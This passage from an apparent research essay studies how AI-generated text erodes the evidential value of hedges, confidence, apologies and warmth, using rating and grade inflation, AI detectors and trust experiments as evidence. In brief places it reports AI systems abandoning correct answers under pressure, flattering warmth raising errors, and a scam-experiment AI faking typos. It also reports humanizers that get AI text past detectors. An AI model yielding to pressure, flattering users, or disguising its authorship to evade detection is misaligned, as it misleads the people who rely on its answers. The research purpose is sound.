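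*Labor market signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports two field experiments in which AI improved cover letters, especially those of weaker applicants, but applicants didn't get more interview invitations. Most of the improvement was in standardised parts of the letter that influenced recruiters less. When recruiters learned that applicants were using AI, they valued good human-written letters more. A sincere writer may therefore gain from other people's use of AI if readers can tell who wrote what. On Freelancer.com, readers mostly couldn't tell, and careful letters lost value whether or not the AI tool had written them.

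### What carries over to hedges, apologies and warmth

A tailored cover letter was informative largely because it took effort to write, and the same is true of a detailed apology or a thoughtful message to a friend in trouble. AI can make these easy to write too, which can make their detail weaker evidence of effort. If recipients then discount all detailed messages, people who write their own apologies will get less credit for them, as happened to workers who wrote their letters without the tool.

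Galdin and Silbert suggest that making writing easier does harm when people write to persuade, because everybody wants to look as good as possible, but can help when they write to inform. A letter asking a judge for a shorter sentence is meant to persuade, much like a job application. A hedge is often meant to inform, since someone who answers a question about a dishwasher may only want the other person to get it right. Hedges also never relied on effort for their value, so the fact that tailoring lost its value as a signal in cover letters is weak evidence about what will happen to hedges.

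Employers could also compare dozens of letters for the same job, each next to the worker's past reviews. Zhu and Molnar found that people who receive a single personal message rarely suspect AI, so they would probably discount apologies and warmth more slowly than employers discounted letters. But a friend or relative has years of shared history with the sender, which may be better evidence of goodwill than the wording of a message or a stranger's star rating.

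A bigger difference is that a coding job ends within days or weeks and the employer can see whether the code works, whereas people may never find out that an apology or a show of warmth was insincere. Employers in 2024 still favoured letters that had stopped predicting good work, even though they could inspect the finished job. People could therefore go on trusting apologies and warmth long after the words have stopped being useful evidence of sincerity.

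## What earlier cases of inflated cues predict

Employers on Freelancer.com put less weight on tailored letters within weeks. Other cues became common or easy to produce long before AI could write, and the records for some of them cover years. The best records are for online ratings and school grades. The evidence on company apologies comes mostly from one very large experiment, and the evidence on reference letters, storm warnings and words like "very" is thinner.

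### Five-star ratings

A top rating is supposed to show that a customer was especially pleased. In *Reputation Inflation*, Filippas, Horton and Golden (2020) studied a large online marketplace where employers hire people for remote work such as programming and data entry. The share of completed jobs that earned five stars rose from 33 per cent at the start of 2007 to 85 per cent by May 2016. The average rating rose from 3.74 to 4.85, and nearly half of that rise came in 2007 alone.

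Ratings might have risen because workers got better, so the researchers compared the stars with the comments employers wrote alongside them. They trained a program on the earliest data to predict a job's stars from its comment, then applied it to later comments. By 2016, the comments would have earned an average of 4.25 stars under the old standards, but employers were giving 4.86. On this estimate, falling standards caused about two thirds of the rise. When the researchers trained the program on a later period, the estimate was 57 per cent.

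Good ratings had always been easy to give, but people felt bad about giving bad ones. For ten months the site also collected feedback that it promised to keep private. About 15 per cent of employers said privately that they probably or definitely wouldn't hire the worker again, but fewer than 4 per cent publicly gave three stars or less. Of those who said they definitely wouldn't rehire the worker, 28 per cent publicly gave more than four stars.

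Employers might have inflated scores because they feared an angry reply or because they felt bad about harming someone's prospects. In March 2015 the site began publishing averages of the private scores, updating them only after five new scores so that workers couldn't tell who had given which. The scores started rising at once, while the tone of the comments hardly changed. Anonymity protects an employer from retaliation but not from guilt, so guilt seems to explain much of the inflation.

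In Filippas and colleagues' mathematical model, inflation makes good ratings less informative but leaves bad ratings as informative as before. Suppose half the workers are good and do good work 80 per cent of the time, and the rest do good work 20 per cent of the time. If every employer rates honestly, a worker with a good rating has an 80 per cent chance of being a good worker, and one with a bad rating has a 20 per cent chance. Suppose instead that only one in five employers who get bad work give it a bad rating. The chance after a good rating falls to 53 per cent, but the chance after a bad rating is still 20 per cent. The likelihood ratio of a good rating drops from 4 to 1.14, while that of a bad rating stays at 1/4. Bad ratings do become rarer, falling from 50 per cent of jobs to 10 per cent.

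If employers are more willing to report a disaster than a minor failure, a bad rating suggests a more serious failure as bad ratings become rarer. That gives a kind-hearted employer more reason to avoid giving one.

In the actual data, the share of the variation in ratings not explained by which worker was rated rose from 32 to 70 per cent between 2007 and 2016. If workers' abilities stayed equally spread out and different employers' errors are independent, it takes about five ratings from 2016 to match the information in one from 2007. This matters a lot for a worker with two ratings, though hardly at all for one with a hundred. *Learning from Online Ratings* (Hui, Klein and Stahl, 2024) reports a similarly reassuring result for established sellers. In their model, fitted to eBay data, buyers can identify a seller's type correctly more than 95 per cent of the time after 25 transactions,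 even though the ratings are biased.

People seem to react when ratings get less informative. Aziz, Li and Telang, in *The Consequences of Rating Inflation on Platforms*, worked with a food delivery company in Asia that had earlier lowered and spread out its displayed ratings to make them more useful. In April 2017 the company went back to the old display rule for 48 restaurants in one neighbourhood. Their average rating rose from 3.45 to 4.16 stars, and the variance between restaurants fell by 55 per cent. Compared with the rest of the city, customers tried about 7 per cent fewer new restaurants over the next four weeks, and sales shifted towards the popular ones. Customers also ordered about 3.5 per cent more often, although that estimate is only weakly significant.

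The company then dropped the stricter ratings across the city, and eventually nationwide, because its priority at that stage was more orders. Whoever controls a cue can therefore profit from inflating it, at least for a while.

### School and university grades

A high grade should show that a student has mastered the subject. Rinard (2026) reports in *I Voted for the Cap on A's* that the share of students getting an A in Harvard's philosophy courses rose from 30 per cent in 2015–16 to 66 per cent ten years later. Assuming teachers rank students perfectly, an A used to show that a student was in the top 30 per cent and now shows only that she is in the top 66 per cent. A lower grade used to show that she was in the bottom 70 per cent and now shows that she is in the bottom 34 per cent.

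An employer therefore learns less from an A and more from the lack of one, and these two changes roughly cancel out. By Skyrms's measure, knowing whether a student got an A could provide at most 0.88 bits of information when 30 per cent of students got one, and at most 0.92 bits when 66 per cent did. The limit is highest when exactly half the students get the grade. The share of five-star ratings rose well past half, so their limit fell from 0.92 bits to 0.61. More top marks don't always mean less information, but they do once nearly everybody gets them.

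Harvard has decided to limit A grades before then. The Harvard Crimson's *As the Grade Cap Looms, Arts and Performance-Based Classes Prepare to 'Nudge'* (2026) reports that from autumn 2027 teachers in most courses can give an A to no more than 20 per cent of students plus four. That allows 8 in a class of 20 and 44 in a class of 200. Some performance courses may drop letter grades.

American high schools have a longer record of grade inflation. *High School Grade Inflation and Academically Discrepant College Readiness Indicators* (Sanchez, 2026) reports that students' average grade rose from 3.23 to 3.43 on a four-point scale between 2014–15 and 2023–24, while average scores on the ACT, a college admissions test, fell. According to The Hechinger Report, students who scored 25 on the ACT had an average grade of 3.5 in 2010 and 3.7 in 2021. Grades rose fastest around the pandemic, when many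 schools adopted "no harm" grading policies.

Sanchez estimates that about 28 per cent of students now have grades well above what their test scores suggest. But so many students no longer report their grades that he had to fill in the missing ones statistically. He also works for the company that runs the ACT, which benefits if colleges stop trusting grades.

Evidence on how well high school grades predict college outcomes is mixed. ACT's *New Post-COVID Study Finds High School GPA is Becoming a Less Reliable* (2024) found that after the start of the pandemic, school grades became a less consistent predictor of first-year college grades, while test scores held fairly steady. Yet Chen and Sanchez (2024), in *Has the Predictive Validity of High School GPA and ACT Scores*, found that grades became a better predictor of who enrolled in college between 2010 and 2021. These findings can both be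 true, because enrolment depends partly on whom colleges admit, and colleges that stop requiring tests have to rely more on grades. Grades could then predict enrolment better even if they have become a poorer guide to what students know.

Some colleges have noticed a problem. A working group at UC San Diego reported that the number of new students with maths skills below high-school level rose nearly thirtyfold between 2020 and 2025. Marginal Revolution's *UCSD Faculty Sound Alarm on Declining Student Skills* (2025) quotes an early version of the report, which noted that many of these students had high grades. The working group blamed grade inflation along with the pandemic, the end of admissions tests and more admissions from under-resourced schools, so the rise doesn't measure how far grades had lost their meaning. Daily Bruin (2026) reports that by June 2026 the university's faculty had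 proposed a review of how it ensures that students are prepared, and admissions tests were being discussed again. ACT's *Colleges may be adjusting their interpretation of applicants’ high school GPAs* (2024) suggests that colleges had already started to read the same grades more sceptically, though it still calls grades an important predictor.

### Company apologies

A company that apologises implies that it regrets a failure and will try not to repeat it. In *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (2019), Halperin, Ho and colleagues tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers. Three of the four researchers worked for Uber at the time. The experiment covered roughly the most delayed 5 per cent of trips in six cities. An hour after such a trip, riders got an apology by email, a $5 coupon, both or neither.

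Riders who received no apology after a late trip spent 5 to 10 per cent less than similar riders whose trip had been on time. An apology without a coupon did not reliably change spending over the following week, and after 12 weeks the riders who had received one were spending slightly less than those who had received nothing. A coupon raised spending in the first week by about 1.5 per cent, even after the researchers subtracted the discount, and adding an apology to it made little difference.

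For riders who had two or three late trips, a second apology with a coupon had no clear effect on spending. A third made riders spend less than others who had also had three late trips but received only two apologies. Halperin and colleagues think riders took an apology as a promise to do better, so each further late trip looked like a broken promise.

Their theory also predicts that apologies will have no effect if trustworthy and untrustworthy companies apologise equally often, which in this report's terms means a likelihood ratio of 1. An automatic email takes so little effort that any company can send one.

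The experiment has no earlier period for comparison, so it can't show that emailed apologies used to be worth more. It also measured spending, and riders opened only about 30 per cent of the emails. Halperin and colleagues cite an experiment by Abeler and colleagues on an auction site, in which a plain apology got more customers to change a bad rating than money did. But changing a rating is free, and customers may have seen the money as a bribe.

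### Reference letters, tornado warnings and "very"

A reference letter is supposed to give the writer's honest opinion of a candidate. Writers praise readily because they usually like the candidate, and frank criticism could lose the candidate the place. In 1981, Baxter and colleagues found that letters one person wrote about two applicants had more in common than letters two people wrote about the same applicant, so the letters partly described the writer. When Kuncel, Kochevar and Ones pooled later studies in 2014, letters still weakly predicted students' performance and added some information about who would finish a degree. Neither study tracked letters over time, so it isn't clear how informative they were to begin with or how fast they became less so. American emergency medicine programmes have partly replaced letters with a standard form on which the writer compares the applicant with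 others.

Forecasters face far more criticism for missing a tornado than for a false alarm, and about three quarters of US tornado warnings are false alarms. Simmons and Sutter estimated in 2009 that tornadoes killed between 12 and 29 per cent more people where the false-alarm rate was one standard deviation higher, which suggests that residents had begun to ignore warnings. But a decade later, Lim, Liu and Egnoto surveyed more than 4,000 people in the south-eastern United States and found that a county's false-alarm rate didn't predict whether people said they took shelter, and that most people thought the warnings were more accurate than they were.

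It still makes sense to heed tornado warnings. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a tornado in a given area and hour is 1 in 10,000. A warning that is right one time in four raises the odds from 1:9,999 to 1:3, a likelihood ratio of over 3,000. Going down to the basement takes a few minutes, and staying upstairs could kill you. A cue that is wrong most of the time can therefore still be excellent evidence if the event is rare, and worth acting on if missing the event would be terrible.

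Intensifiers, words that strengthen a claim, lose force because speakers choose the strongest one available. "Very" comes from an Old French word for "true", and "awfully" and "terribly" once suggested awe and terror. In 2003, the linguists Ito and Tagliamonte analysed recordings from York and found that older speakers preferred "very", while younger ones had moved towards "really". The change takes generations, and speakers keep finding replacements, so they can still express strong feelings.

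Linguists can't easily measure how much force a word has lost, but the marketplace ratings provide some evidence. Employers who called a worker's performance "terrible" gave an average of 1.4 stars in 2008 and 2.4 in 2015. That could mean that "terrible" had weakened or that stars had inflated. Phrases of praise such as "good job" help distinguish the two. They also came with more stars in 2015, whereas they would have come with fewer if the praise had weakened faster than the stars.

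But the written comments inflated too, becoming more positive in the months when private scores were falling. One employer described a worker's code as "the most impressive piece of coding in the history of software development". Comments probably lost less of their meaning than stars because they have no top mark, the site doesn't average them, and future employers can't easily compare them.

### The cases compared

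| Case | What the cue indicated | What made it cheap | How far and fast its value fell | Whether receivers noticed | What replaced or supplemented it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-star ratings | A very satisfied customer | Guilt about giving bad ratings | Unexplained variation rose from 32% to 70% in nine years | Partly; diners tried fewer new restaurants when ratings bunched together | Familiar sellers and longer records |
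| Grades | Mastery of a subject | Lenient marking, including pandemic policies | Less consistent predictor of college grades after 2020; not a collapse | Yes, after some years | Renewed interest in tests; caps on A's |
| Reference letters | The writer's honest opinion | Wish to help the candidate | Weak predictor; speed unknown | Some programmes did | Standard forms with comparisons |
| Company apologies | Regret and a plan to do better | Automatic emails | No measured benefit from words alone; a third apology backfired within months | Yes, judging by spending | Coupons |
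| Tornado warnings | A tornado nearby | Fear of missing one | About 75% are false alarms, but still strong evidence | Disputed | Stronger categories such as "tornado emergency" |
| Intensifiers | Strength of feeling | Free to use | Gradual, over generations | Speakers change words | Newer intensifiers |

In several of these cases, the cue clustered at one end of its scale, and its absence became informative. A four-star rating now looks like a complaint, and a lukewarm reference can ruin a candidate's chances. People relying on the cue then turned to other evidence, much as employers on Freelancer.com turned to reputation scores. Diners went back to restaurants they knew, and Harvard is introducing rules to make top grades scarce again.

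The earlier cases suggest that a cue lasts if some senders still have reason to withhold it, if receivers can collect many examples from the same source, or if they can check it against what happened. How easy the cue is to produce doesn't seem to decide whether it survives. Ratings on eBay take seconds, yet buyers can learn from them because the site attaches many of them to one identifiable seller. Tornado warnings survive because tornadoes are so rare and the stakes are so high. Filippas and colleagues predict that ratings of restaurants and films inflate less than ratings of individual workers, because reviewers feel little guilt about giving a business a bad rating and may enjoy a reputation for honesty. A cue is most likely to lose its meaning when it uses a short scale on which everybody wants the top score and comes from someone the receiver will deal with only once.

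Cues also inflated fastest where other senders could copy them immediately. Intensifiers took generations to fade and grades took years, but tailored letters lost half their influence within about a month of a writing tool's launch. Cues that AI can copy should fade at a pace closer to the letters' than the intensifiers', at least where readers can compare many messages.

### Predictions for the four cues

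Hedges are more like bad ratings than good ones, because someone who writes "I'm not sure" risks looking less competent. People and developers who want to impress therefore have a reason to avoid hedges, and the remaining ones should stay informative. Hedges will most likely become rarer but keep most of their value. The main weakness of this prediction is that developers may add routine cautions to avoid liability, much as forecasters over-warn to avoid missing a tornado. People tolerate false tornado alarms because a missed tornado could kill them, but they have little reason to tolerate needless hedges in everyday advice, such as how to fix a dishwasher.

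Confident wording is most like a five-star rating. Most writers would like to sound sure, and an AI system can sound as sure as possible in every sentence. In anonymous text, flat confidence will therefore probably lose much of its value as a cue within months or a few years of AI text becoming common, and readers will probably rely on the source's record instead. A doctor whose patients have seen her proved right many times can keep her authority, just as a seller with hundreds of ratings can keep buyers' trust. The weakest part of this prediction is its assumption that AI systems will remain poorly calibrated, because the best systems have quickly become better at declining to answer instead of guessing.

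The Uber results suggest that an apology in words alone will become weak evidence of remorse, and that people will rely mostly on compensation or changed behaviour. Someone who sends a perfect apology after every offence may look worse than someone who apologises less often. Failing to apologise should also count against people more, because anyone can now produce an apology in seconds. These predictions are weakest for personal apologies, such as a letter from your brother. Uber's riders had no relationship to repair and knew that the company sent such emails in bulk, whereas Zhu and Molnar found that people rarely suspect AI in a personal message.

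Warmth is likely to inflate the most because withholding it hurts someone, as a bad rating does. The delivery company also found that higher ratings brought more orders, even though they made restaurants harder to tell apart, and a chatbot's developer could be tempted to make its tone friendlier for the same reason. A friendly message would then become the minimum, a curt one would look hostile, and people would judge goodwill by actions such as helping them move house. This prediction rests on the loosest comparison of the four, however, because none of the earlier cases measured goodwill itself.

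### Whether it matters that AI systems have no stakes

One objection to these comparisons is that people with something to gain or lose inflated the earlier cues. Employers felt guilty about workers' lost income, forecasters feared blame and Uber wanted its customers back. An AI system doesn't feel that guilt, so it isn't clear why its cues should inflate in the same way.

But the formula for the pooled likelihood ratio contains no term for motive. A confident wrong answer weakens the cue by the same amount whatever the sender's motive, or if there was none. The delivery experiment supports part of this argument. A change in the display rule made ratings higher and less varied without changing reviewers' motives, and customers became less adventurous. The rule compressed existing ratings and didn't add imitators, so the experiment shows only that a cue can lose information without anyone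 having a reason to inflate it.

Motives still matter for predicting what happens next, because they affect how often senders show a cue without the quality it is meant to signal. In Filippas and colleagues' model, inflation levels off once the remaining honest raters value honesty more than they mind the harm it does. An AI system has no such stopping point of its own, but the people around it have stakes in what it says. Someone who asks it to write an apology wants forgiveness, a human rater may reward the reply that sounds surest, and a developer wants users to come back. These interests encourage more confidence and warmth, much as guilt led employers to give five stars.

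The objection works best as a reason for optimism. The marketplace would have had to change how thousands of employers felt about giving bad ratings, and even anonymity didn't do that. A developer can change the wording of millions of answers by changing one AI system, which could reduce the inflation of these cues or increase it.

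## How lost information can be restored

On the appliance forum, the likelihood ratio of flat wording fell from 6 to 1.5 once AI wrote half the answers. Readers could recover the lost information if they knew which answers came from AI, or if the AI system had its own way of showing confidence and doubt. They could also stop relying on wording and look for evidence that is harder to copy, such as a visit. People are already trying several of these remedies, and some are changing how they write so that nobody mistakes them for a chatbot.

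### Labels

An honest label lets readers judge each source by its own record. Since 2 August, the European Union has required that users be told when they are talking to a chatbot and that AI-written text published on matters of public interest carry a label, according to the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). A voluntary code also covers marks that software can read, where technically feasible, according to dig.watch's *EU publishes the final Code for labelling AI-generated content*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* that Anthropic has set out how it will mark Claude's text.

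Montti (2026), in *EU Commission Article 50 AI Transparency Law Has Four Exemptions*, lists four ways publishers can avoid the label these rules require. The rules also don't cover an apology emailed to a friend, because it isn't published.

Asking people to be honest doesn't work very well either, partly because readers think less of senders who admit using AI. American newspapers rarely disclose their use of it, according to *AI use in American newspapers is widespread, uneven, and rarely disclosed* (2025). Applicants to one American master's programme had to sign a statement that they hadn't used generative AI. Isley, Gaebler and Goel ran the essays through the detector GPTZero and found that 56 per cent of the 2025 applicants had probably submitted at least one written mainly by AI (*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, 2026).

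### Detectors

Detectors are programs that estimate whether AI wrote a text. The best ones rarely flag human writing. Epoch AI, a research group, tested the versions of three detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages that people had written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none, while Originality.ai flagged 4 per cent. In a larger test, reported in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026), a newer version of Pangram flagged only 2 of 20,100 web pages from a control period when AI text should have been almost absent. Cheaper tools can be far worse. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) found that open-source detectors misclassified up to 78 per cent of human text.

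All three detectors in Epoch AI's test caught nearly every passage that an AI system wrote from a simple prompt. When the system had first read five passages by a particular author and imitated the style, the detectors missed 10 to 18 per cent, and about a quarter or more in scientific writing.

Even so, a detector that good would help the forum a lot. If it removed 90 per cent of the AI answers and none of the human ones, the AI share of answers would fall from half to 9 per cent, and the ratio for flat wording would rise from 1.5 to 3.6.

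However, people who want to hide their use of AI can do more than imitate a style. They can use *humanizers*, programs that rewrite AI text to get it past detectors. In *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026) had an AI system rewrite each of 642 published abstracts in three ways, then put the results through a humanizer. Before this last step, Pangram missed between 14 and 19 per cent of the rewrites. Afterwards, Pangram and GPTZero each missed more than 96 per cent. If everyone on the forum used a humanizer, the ratio would stay at about 1.5.

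Pangram says it has versions that catch humanized text almost perfectly, but doesn't release them because they flag more human writing.

AI detectors can also flag honest writers. When Karr and colleagues asked an AI system only to improve the prose of existing abstracts, Pangram flagged 64 to 80 per cent of the results and GPTZero flagged 38 to 49 per cent. The instructions allowed more than grammar corrections, so these figures may overstate how often light editing is flagged. A flag shows at most that AI affected the wording, and someone who had an AI system polish her own apology may still have meant all of it.

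Apologies and thank-you notes are also short, which makes them harder to test for AI authorship. Most detectors recommend a minimum length, and *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) gives Turnitin's as 300 words. The essayist Freddie deBoer reports in *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken* (2026) that the detector Pangram rated a section of about 300 words as 100 per cent AI, then rated the 5,000-word essay containing it as 100 per cent human. He says he wrote all of it himself.

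Readers without software do much worse. Isley and colleagues asked admissions officers to judge essays, about half of them AI-written. The officers' discrimination score was 0.70, and they were only about twice as likely to suspect an AI-written essay as a human-written one (a likelihood ratio of about 2). Nearly a third of the essays they suspected were written by people, according to GPTZero. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they thought were AI-written, so some honest applicants probably lost marks for sounding like a chatbot.

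### The dispute over Pangram

In October 2026, *The Atlantic* suggested that AI had written "The Blue Fighter", the story that had just won the Zimbabwean writer Simbarashe Steyn Kundizeza the Caine Prize for African Writing. The AI detector Pangram had flagged almost all of it. Kundizeza denied using AI. According to NPR's *A Zimbabwean writer won a prestigious literary award* (2026), the prize's investigators spent a month interviewing people and studying drafts and timestamps. They established that he had worked on the story for 27 hours, and he kept the prize.

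AI detection can have serious consequences for writers. *Textual sleuths fight AI slop with Pangram* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that people credit Pangram with helping to end a lucrative book deal. The organisers of France's Prix Goncourt dropped a novel by Thélyson Orélien from their longlist after an investigation, though he denied using AI.

*The Atlantic* defended its article by noting that Pangram had rated the work of all 25 previous Caine winners as human. In *Are AI Detectors really racist or is it a false narrative ?* (2026), the AI researcher Tuhin Chakrabarty adds that Pangram also rated two stories Kundizeza wrote before ChatGPT as human. This makes it less likely that his usual style causes false positives. Chakrabarty wondered whether an AI-powered editing tool had been used on the text. That would fit the results of Karr and colleagues, but it is speculation.

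Critics also accuse detectors of racial bias, since the authors involved in this year's literary scandals weren't white. They usually cite a 2023 study in which detectors often misjudged non-native English writers. That study predates Pangram, and NPR reports that most studies of Pangram have found no such errors. Isley and colleagues also found that GPTZero's false-positive rate was no higher for international applicants.

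Accusations of AI use can be biased even if the detection software isn't. If critics check only African prizewinners, they will find AI use only in that group. Reijers (2026), in *Pangram Overreach and the Context of Truth-finding*, therefore argues that people should pay more attention to who uses the tool and where.

A detector's low error rate also doesn't show whether it is right about a particular text, a problem the linguist Emily Bender discusses in *Pangram is not an oracle* (2026). Suppose someone looking for a scandal checks 20,000 texts, 20 of them written by AI. If the detector catches 18 of those and wrongly flags 2 human texts, it makes only 4 errors in 20,000, but one in ten of the texts it flags was written by a human.

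In *Sincerity and Artificiality*, Baskin (2026) argues that most objections to Pangram are wrong, and that its critics care about other things more than knowing whether a person wrote what they read. He wants to know because reading is one of the main ways he learns what other people think and feel, including people who don't write especially well. This reason applies even more strongly to caring who wrote an apology.

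The evidence supports treating a flag from a good detector as a strong reason to look further, but not as proof. Karr and colleagues recommend checking drafts and revision histories and asking the author to explain the work. Pangram now offers a playback feature that shows whether someone typed or pasted text into a Google document. But anyone can fake such a record by retyping a chatbot's letter. Checks like these also suit literary prizes better than friendships, because few people would ask a friend for the drafts of an apology.

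### Whether people learn what each source's messages mean

Labeling messages as human or AI restores a cue's meaning only if readers learn what the cue means when each of them uses it. In *Humans learn to prefer trustworthy AI over human partners* (2025), Jiang, Brinkmann and colleagues tested this in three experiments with 975 people. In each round, a selector with 10 points asked two candidates a question, read their replies, and then either kept the points or invested them in one candidate. That candidate received triple the amount and decided how much to give back. In the mixed groups, half the candidates were bots running on GPT-4o.

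The bots gave back about 19 points, compared with about 11 for people. Bots were also better at keeping their promises, and their replies were two and a half times as long. Someone who always picked the longer reply would have chosen the most profitable candidate 76 per cent of the time. When the researchers hid which candidates were bots, selectors chose that candidate only 63 per cent of the time, even in the second half of the game.

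The selectors had mixed up the two sources, bots and people. Good experiences with bots made them expect more from people, and disappointing experiences with people made them expect less from bots. *Miscalibrated trust hinders effective partner choices in human-AI collectives* reports that by the last round of the first experiment, selectors expected nearly 14 points from people who gave back fewer than 10.

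Labels eventually changed this. In the first two rounds of the second experiment, selectors who could see which candidates were bots chose them 36 per cent of the time and people 53 per cent, although they didn't expect bots to give back less than people. In the second half, they chose bots 54 per cent of the time and people 39 per cent, having learned to take a bot's promise at face value and to discount a person's.

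In a longer game of 18 rounds, selectors who weren't shown labels increasingly kept their points instead of investing in anyone. So when people can't tell sources apart, they may eventually trust everyone less.

The experiments also offer some evidence on whether people learn separate rules for AI systems and for each other. Selectors mostly did when they saw labels and mostly didn't without them. But they found out the result of every choice immediately, which rarely happens with an apology. The bots were also more trustworthy than the people, so labels helped the bots. If the bots were friendly but unreliable, the same learning should help people instead.

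### Giving AI systems their own cues

Readers would need labels less if AI systems didn't sound like people. Jiang and colleagues suggest that AI systems could develop distinctive cues to distinguish themselves from less trustworthy humans. Such cues could also help people. If the forum's AI system marked every answer with a percentage and never used flat wording or verbal hedges, the formula for those two cues would no longer include its answers. The ratio for a person's flat answer would return to 6, however many answers AI wrote.

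Percentages are clearer than words because "70 per cent" has a fixed meaning. Li and Steyvers found that, with feedback, people can learn to correct an overconfident system's percentages.

In tests by Terranova and colleagues, the percentages AI systems stated outright were less well calibrated than their worded hedges. Switching to numbers before calibration improves could therefore make AI answers harder to judge. Users would lose the "I'm not sure, but" that helped people in Kim's experiment avoid wrong medical answers. Badly calibrated percentages from AI systems could also make the percentages doctors and weather forecasters use less informative.

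An AI system could also apologise only when it states what it got wrong and gives a corrected answer. Fewer than half of the apologies that Alnasser and colleagues collected came with a changed or softened answer, so most would disappear. The rest would reliably show that the answer had changed, though not that it had improved, because AI systems sometimes abandon correct answers under pressure. The user would still have a specific claim to check. Some users might find such a system rude and switch to a more apologetic competitor. Of the three changes, this one seems to offer the most information for the smallest loss.

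Reducing unprompted warmth involves a harder tradeoff. A chatbot could be neutral about a tax return and still be kind to someone whose father has just died, which would preserve warmth for the people who benefit most from it. But in the Oxford experiment, the warm systems made the most additional errors when users were sad or held a false belief. Saving warmth for sad users would keep it where it may do the most harm, unless developers also train the system to stay accurate.

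The distinct cues in all three designs can make a chatbot's own replies easier to interpret, but they do little for messages that people send under their own names. A forum member can delete the percentage before pasting in an answer, and a man who asks for help with an apology to his sister wants it to sound like him.

### Time, presence and shared history

The researcher Andrea Baronchelli got an email from a stranger who praised his papers in detail. He enjoyed it for about ten seconds, then wondered whether the stranger had just pasted the abstracts into a chatbot. In *The love letter problem* (2026), he compares a sincere letter to *proof of work*, an idea that Cynthia Dwork and Moni Naor proposed in 1992 to stop junk mail. The sender's computer has to solve a moderately hard puzzle before an email is accepted. The computation is negligible for ten messages but prohibitive for ten million.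 A love letter worked in a similar way, because it took an evening that the writer could not spend on anybody else.

With AI, the writer no longer has to spend an evening writing, but the reader still has to spend time reading. Baronchelli expects sincere people to suffer most. If readers discount every warm email, people who mean theirs may stop writing them, much as owners of good used cars stop selling when buyers can't tell good cars from bad ones. The mimic-to-model ratio, here the ratio of insincere warm emails to sincere ones, would then rise even if people used AI no more than before.

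Live conversation is harder to fake than text, but AI systems are getting better at it. Baronchelli describes how some London restaurants went back to phone bookings in November to keep out AI agents, and the agents then started phoning. An agent can make a thousand calls at once, while a person can sit at only one table at a time. He concludes that turning up in person is the only proof of work left.

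Apologising in person proves that a particular person gave up some time, but it is good evidence of remorse only if people who aren't sorry wouldn't make the same trip. Suppose someone who is sorry would spend up to eight hours travelling there and back to apologise, and someone who isn't would spend up to two. If they live 20 minutes away, both will come, so the visit is no evidence of remorse. If the journey takes three hours each way, only the sorry person will come. If it takes eight hours each way, neither will, and it would be unfair to hold their absence against them.

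Baronchelli acknowledges that relying on presence is unfair because it favours people who live nearby or can pay for the train, and he thinks a world in which care has to be shown in person is a smaller one. A friend can allow for a long journey or a sick child, but an institution may not. Isley and colleagues found that 69 per cent of international applicants had submitted AI-written essays, compared with 39 per cent of domestic ones. If the programme replaced essays with interviews on campus, the group that used AI more would also have further to travel.

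A live conversation by video would be cheaper. Baronchelli recommends oral exams, in which the examiner can watch a student think. These exams bring back the pauses and hedges that people can't fully control, but they may penalise students who are nervous or speaking a second language.

Workers can also prove effort without travelling. On Freelancer.com, the time workers spent on an application still predicted good work in 2024, after how well they tailored it had stopped doing so. The site could show employers that time. But once workers knew it mattered, some would leave the page open while doing something else.

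Shared history is harder to fake. If your brother has driven you to hospital twice, you have evidence of his goodwill that doesn't depend on who wrote his birthday message. But this evidence takes years to build, so it doesn't help a stranger who wants to thank you for your papers.

### Changing how people write

Many writers now worry about sounding like AI. Hale's *Study finds people are starting to fear sounding like AI* (2026) reports this concern among professional content creators, and The Week's *Pangram* (2026) reports that the AI detector of that name is making authors alter their writing. Writers can avoid words such as "delve", or leave in a few imperfections to show that a person wrote the text.

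Rough edges such as typos are evidence of a human author only until someone has an AI system copy them. Suppose people leave a typo in 30 per cent of their emails and AI systems in 2 per cent. A typo then has a likelihood ratio of 15 in favour of a human author. If senders ask for typos and AI emails also contain them 30 per cent of the time, the ratio falls to 1. Senders can ask an AI system for any mark they can describe and have it imitate others from a few examples, and they can even include a private joke in the prompt. The AI system in the romance-baiting experiment already made deliberate typos.

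Typical AI phrases are also weak evidence that AI was used in any one text. Furze (2026), in *AI;DR*, cites a study of 15 million biomedical abstracts which estimated that AI had processed at least 13.5 per cent of those from 2024. At that rate, even if a word were five times as common in AI-processed abstracts as in the others, most abstracts containing it would not have been processed by AI.

Some readers have stopped trying to work it out. "Ai;dr", short for "AI, didn't read", began as a joke in 2024 and caught on in February 2026, when a developer asked in a blog post, "Why should I bother to read something someone else couldn't be bothered to write?" Max Spero, one of Pangram's founders, makes much the same complaint in Columbia Journalism Review's *Pangram dreams of a slop-free future* (2026).

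Refusing to read could discourage mimics by taking away what they gain, just as predators do when they start eating milk snakes. But it also punishes people whose writing merely looks like AI, and people who used AI carefully. Furze points out that a writer may make hundreds of decisions about what to keep or reject that the reader can't see. A strict ai;dr reader would have missed the argument in Baronchelli's essay, which ends with a note that AI helped him research, draft and edit it, though the ideas are his own.

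People may also be starting to sound like AI without using it. Hiromu Yakura and colleagues found in 2024 that speakers in academic talks on YouTube used words such as "delve" more often after ChatGPT's release, though some may have been reading scripts that AI helped write. In Jiang and colleagues' experiments, people who competed with bots hardly changed their style, but they had little reason to copy the bots' longer replies because selectors didn't favour them.

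Hedges and confident wording lose little meaning when people pick up a word like "delve" from AI systems, but they would lose more if people picked up the habit of sounding sure. Suppose the people on the forum began to state 20 per cent of their wrong answers flatly instead of 10 per cent, while still stating 60 per cent of their right ones flatly. The likelihood ratio for their own flat answers would fall from 6 to 3, and even labelling every AI answer perfectly wouldn't restore it.

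## How to measure whether a cue is losing its value

If people on the forum started to sound more confident than they should, their readers might trust them just as much as before, so a survey of trust wouldn't reveal the problem. Researchers would have to measure cue validity and cue use separately and repeat both measurements over time.

### Brunswik's lens model

The psychologist Egon Brunswik's *lens model* separates a cue's validity from its use. In the model, a judge can't see the fact that matters, such as tomorrow's weather, and has to infer it from cues, such as today's temperature. A cue's validity is how closely it is related to the fact, and its use is how closely it is related to the judge's opinion.

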